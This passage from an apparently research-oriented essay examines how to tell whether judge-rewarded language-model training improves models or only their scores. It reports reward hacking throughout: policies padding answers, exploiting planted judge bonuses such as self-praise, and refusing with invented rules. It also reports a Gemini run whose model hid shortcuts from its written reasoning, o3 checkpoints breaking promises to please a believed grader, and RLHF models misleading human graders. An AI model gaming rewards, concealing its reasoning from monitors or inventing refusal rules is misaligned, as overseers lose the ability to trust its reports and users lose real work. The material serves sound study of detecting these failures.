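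Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit in the one direct test of penalties, which seem an obvious remedy if rubrics reward answers too much for adding material. Their policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench prompts both with and without these penalties, called pitfall criteria. They suggest that a model writing a rubric in advance can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make.

Some of these pitfalls were also poorly suited to penalizing padding. In the bicarbonate example, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, so the penalty is another reason to add text. HealthBench was also a weak test of these penalties, because most of the weight in its rubrics rewards answers for including something. A policy that learned to write shorter and more accurate answers might gain little there.

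Better penalties would target mistakes the policy actually makes and would grow with the number of mistakes. A factual precision score, such as VeriScore's, penalizes additional mistakes because every unsupported claim lowers it. Mahmoud and colleagues leave targeted penalties to future work, so the effect of such penalties on the decline they measured is still unknown.

### Finding reward hacking in the training logs

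Developers can also look for reward hacking in the training logs, which record the policy's answers and their scores. To test such methods, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a judge. The reward was:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

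The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format in the medical task, each of which was rare in that task.

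They defined the start of hacking as the point where the planted bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature it rewarded had become common among high-scoring answers. An AI agent then tried to find that point from the logs without being told which feature the bonus rewarded.

| Task and planted feature | Association with good answers | Hacking began at step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
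| Instructions: certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Medicine: blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medicine: certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medicine: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

The association is an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and bad answers, and a lower value means it was more common in bad ones. Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if it was more common in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with those answers' real strengths. Thoroughness is also common in good answers, so a policy may learn early to exploit a judge's preference for it.

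The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, and searches for the step at which the change began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 for general-purpose coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed hacking in three of the six runs. A self-praising answer can look normal unless it is compared with earlier answers that contained no self-praise.

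The damage didn't always show up on standard benchmarks. After training with the self-praise bonus on the instruction task, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had a single planted feature that is easy to recognise once someone points it out. A gradual increase in loosely relevant facts, like the one in the medical answers at Scale AI, would probably be harder to find. The agent also doesn't correct the reward, so after it finds where the hacking began, developers still have to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the judge or the rubric before they continue training.

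## What evidence would show that the model improved and not only its score?

A model's score may be higher after training because the model got better at the task, or because it learned to exploit a quirk of the judge, satisfied a rubric that leaves something out, or started to write longer answers. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, based on which of these explanations they rule out.

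| Evidence that the trained model is better | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | Training failed to raise the reward | Any form of reward hacking |
| Held-out judge of another model family, same rubric | A quirk of the training judge alone | Quirks the judges share, or gaps in the rubric |
| Held-out judge without the rubric | Gaps in the rubric | Tricks that work on most language models |
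| Tasks with known answers | Mistakes by a judge | Gains only on work that a program can check |
| People checking each claim against sources | More false or invented claims | True claims that don't answer the question |
| Experts who don't know which model wrote which answer | Tricks that work only on language models | Persuasive errors that the experts miss |
| Outcomes in use | Answers that only look better | Differences between users, unless chance decides who gets which model |

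The order is only a rough guide. A test with known answers is better evidence of correctness than any judge's score because it involves no judge, but it can't show whether a 6,000-word report covers the right topics. Someone who checks an answer about the old bridge against the town history would catch an invented architect, but might not notice that the answer never explains why the bridge closed.

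Outcomes are hard to measure because they appear late. A council ordering 200 reports on its bridges could randomly choose which model writes each one. Its engineers could then count, for each model, the statements they had to correct and the decisions they later reversed. Star ratings are much weaker evidence because readers give them before finding out whether the report was right.

### When two judges' scores move apart

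Comparing the training judge with a held-out judge can reveal reward hacking even if both are biased. Yang and colleagues give the argument in their study of rubric dropout. In simplified form, each judge's average score is:

score = true quality + the judge's bias

Suppose the training judge always scores answers 30 points too high and the held-out judge always scores them five points too low. If training raises true quality by ten points, both scores still rise by ten, and if quality falls, both scores fall. So when one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's bias must have changed as the policy changed.

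In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the held-out judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. They treat this movement in opposite directions as evidence of hacking. The gap between the scores also widened from 29 to 44 points, but they draw no conclusion from its size, because a strict held-out judge would produce a large gap without any hacking.

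The argument doesn't show which judge was wrong. A held-out judge biased against long answers would give lower scores as the answers grew, even if they were getting better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. These problems make it much more likely that the training judge's scores had become too high.

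### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Scores from two judges can both rise without the model improving. If both judges overrate the same feature, both scores become more inflated as the policy learns to produce it. Suppose each judge misses 30% of serious defects. Only 9% of defects would get past both judges if their mistakes were independent, but 30% would if they missed the same defects, and training would make those defects more common.

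The refusals with invented rules that Liu and colleagues found scored highly with the training judge, the larger gold judge and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, but it and the gold judge are both OpenAI models. Liu and colleagues did not use the benchmark's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce, so it is unclear whether a judge from a third company would have rejected the refusals.

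The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. A sudden late jump is a good reason to read the answers, whichever judge gave the scores. Policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B scored lower on the outside benchmark than the one trained from Llama-3.1-8B, so an experiment with a single starting model could easily miss such a strategy or exaggerate how common it is.

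Removing the rubric helps with a different problem, which is that the rubric has gaps. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, even the policy that did best without the rubric won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model. But the graders were still language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that these graders share weaknesses with the training judges.

### When a score improves and behaviour doesn't

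Developers can look for reward hacking in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this works only if training hasn't changed what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

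Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features fairly measure the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

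Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the same thing could happen with a judge of long reports. If the judge penalises a policy for writing "I couldn't find the closing date" in its reasoning, the policy may learn to leave out the admission and still invent a date.

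### Does the model follow its users or its grader?

Scores also can't distinguish a model that does what its users want from one that does what it expects the grader to reward when both aims lead to the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

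The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader therefore mattered much more at the later checkpoint. On 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, their relative influence changed little.

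Both sets of documents sharply lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of broken promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training because a model can interpret a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did this and submitted the code that users were said to prefer. Reading the model's reasoning would also not have revealed some cases in which it acted to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but discussed it in only 30% to 32%.

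A developer could adapt the method to long reports. One copy of the policy would learn that the grader favours long reports and users prefer short ones, and the other copy would learn the opposite. If the first copy then wrote much longer reports than the second, report length would depend more on what the policy had learned about the grader than on what it had learned about users. A policy could pass this test and still be hacking the reward because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can learn behaviour that earns a high reward without representing the grader. A small model that has learned to pad its answers, for example, may have no beliefs about why padding works.

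### How far can people be trusted as graders?

Human judges also have weaknesses, though not all the same ones as language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. People had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. They approved more answers after the model was trained, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 on programming problems.

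Those models are far weaker than current ones, and readers with more time might have done better. But in *Lost in Stories*, a more recent study, professional novelists reading quickly also missed most of the planted contradictions.

Human graders also disagree with one another. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders on single criteria about as well as human graders of similar material agree with each other. On a narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk, a strong judge model may be as good as another expert.

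The main reason to use experts is that they make different mistakes from the judge, and the policy hasn't been trained for thousands of steps against them. This advantage shrinks if the judge was trained on human preferences, because a trick that works on the judge may well work on people too. Experts are more useful when they have plenty of time, the source documents and a specific task, such as checking ten claims from each report, than when they only say which of two reports they prefer.

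### A more decisive experiment

The different explanations for a higher score make different predictions, so an experiment can test them against each other. It would train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with three different rewards:

1. **The judge's score**, which is the method under test.
2. **Length alone.** An answer earns more the closer its length is to that of the judge-trained policy's answers at the same step.
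3. **A random number**, which has nothing to do with the answer.

Training can improve a model's results for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for rewards based on the right answers. Training seems to have strengthened the model's existing and useful habit of reasoning in computer code. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. This matters because many studies of judges as rewards train Qwen models. Random rewards might not help as much with long reports, but this is easy to test.

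A policy can earn the length reward by repeating itself, and beating a policy that writes nonsense is weak evidence of improvement. A harder comparison is with the starting model, prompted to write a report of the same length.

The experiment also needs a check that its tests can detect reward hacking. One way is to train another copy of the model with a judge that has a known flaw. Wang and colleagues did this by giving bonuses for features such as self-praise. They also trained a policy with the same judge but no bonus. The scores below are from HealthBench, the medical test.

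| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 42.8 |
| Judge without a planted flaw | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

All three policies trained with a planted bonus learned to exploit it, yet two of them still scored higher than the starting model. If only the scores before and after training were compared, both would look like successes. Comparing them with the policy trained with the unflawed judge shows how much performance was lost to the hacking. On some benchmarks, even this comparison is misleading. After instruction-following training, the policy that praised itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5, so the benchmark ranked them in the wrong order.

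### Using planted errors to check the experts

Experts may find fewer errors in the trained model's answers because there are fewer, or because the remaining ones are harder to notice. Planting known errors in some answers from each model helps to tell these apart, since it shows what share of errors the experts catch. Suppose they review 100 answers from each model:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
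|---|---|---|
| Real errors that experts found | 30 | 24 |
| Share of planted errors that experts found | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated number of real errors | 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 | 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60 |

The trained model looks better on the raw error count but worse after the correction. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably too optimistic for a trained model. Its remaining errors are the ones that thousands of rounds of grading didn't remove, and the planted errors haven't been through that process, so the true number of errors could be even higher.

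The experts should have had no part in designing the reward, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which answer or which result the researchers hope for. They should read the answers in random order. The researchers also need to choose the final checkpoint and the main measure before the experts begin, or they could later pick whichever combination looks best.

The experiment could turn out in several ways:

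| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experts prefer the judge-trained policy to all the others, and it makes fewer errors | It improved |
| It beats the starting model but not the random-reward policy | Almost any training would have helped |
| It beats the random-reward policy but not answers of the same length | Longer answers |
| The training judge prefers it and the experts don't | Reward hacking |

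### How many comparisons and training runs?

Suppose the trained model really wins 55% of comparisons with the starting model, not counting ties. How many comparisons does it take to tell this from the 50% that chance would produce? By the usual standards, the test should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula correspond to those two standards:

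comparisons = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, the researchers need about 975 pairs. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because several verdicts on one prompt aren't independent evidence.

Larger differences take far fewer comparisons to detect. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 195. The human test of LongReward had 31 comparisons without a tie, enough to reliably detect a true win rate of about 74%. The trained model won 87% of them. A test of that size would usually miss a true win rate of 55%.

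Reading takes most of the time. Two reports of 6,000 words each take about 50 minutes to read at 240 words per minute, so 780 comparisons require about 650 hours, not including fact-checking. Also comparing the trained policy with the length and random-reward policies would roughly triple that. It is sensible to test the policy with held-out judges and known answers first, and have experts compare its reports only if it passes.

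Even 780 comparisons describe only one trained model. If researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, which changes the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples, they get a somewhat different model. The table shows how many comparisons, in total across all runs, would be needed to detect an average win rate of 55% if the win rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

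| Training runs | Comparisons needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | About 13,500 |
| 5 | About 1,800 |
| 10 | About 1,100 |

The calculation treats the three-point spread between runs as known. Researchers who have to estimate it from a handful of runs need somewhat more data. Comparisons with the length and random-reward policies also need somewhat more, because those policies vary between runs too. Training a small policy several more times could well cost less than collecting 10,000 expert comparisons.

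Repeated runs are rare in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, because of the cost, and Yang and colleagues repeated only one.

### How the main studies did

The table applies four of these tests to studies that used a judge's grades in training. "Passed" means the trained model did better than the model it started from, and "omitted" means the study did not report the test. The entry for Mahmoud and colleagues covers their medical run with the strong judge, and the entry for Liu and colleagues covers the policy that learned to refuse.

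| Study | Other judges, criteria like those in training | Other judges, different criteria | Known answers | People reading the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongReward | Passed | Passed | Passed, with GPT-4o comparing the answers | Passed, but two of the authors were the graders |
| Meta's factuality reward | Passed | Passed narrowly | Omitted | Omitted |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering* | Omitted | Omitted | Passed | Omitted |
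| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Strong results, but no comparison with the starting model |
| Liu and colleagues | Passed by fooling the judge | Passed on creative writing by fooling the judge | Omitted | Failed |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Passed | Failed | Omitted | Omitted |
| Yang and colleagues | Score fell after an early peak | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

None of the seven reports a policy trained on random rewards or on length alone, and none measures outcomes in use.
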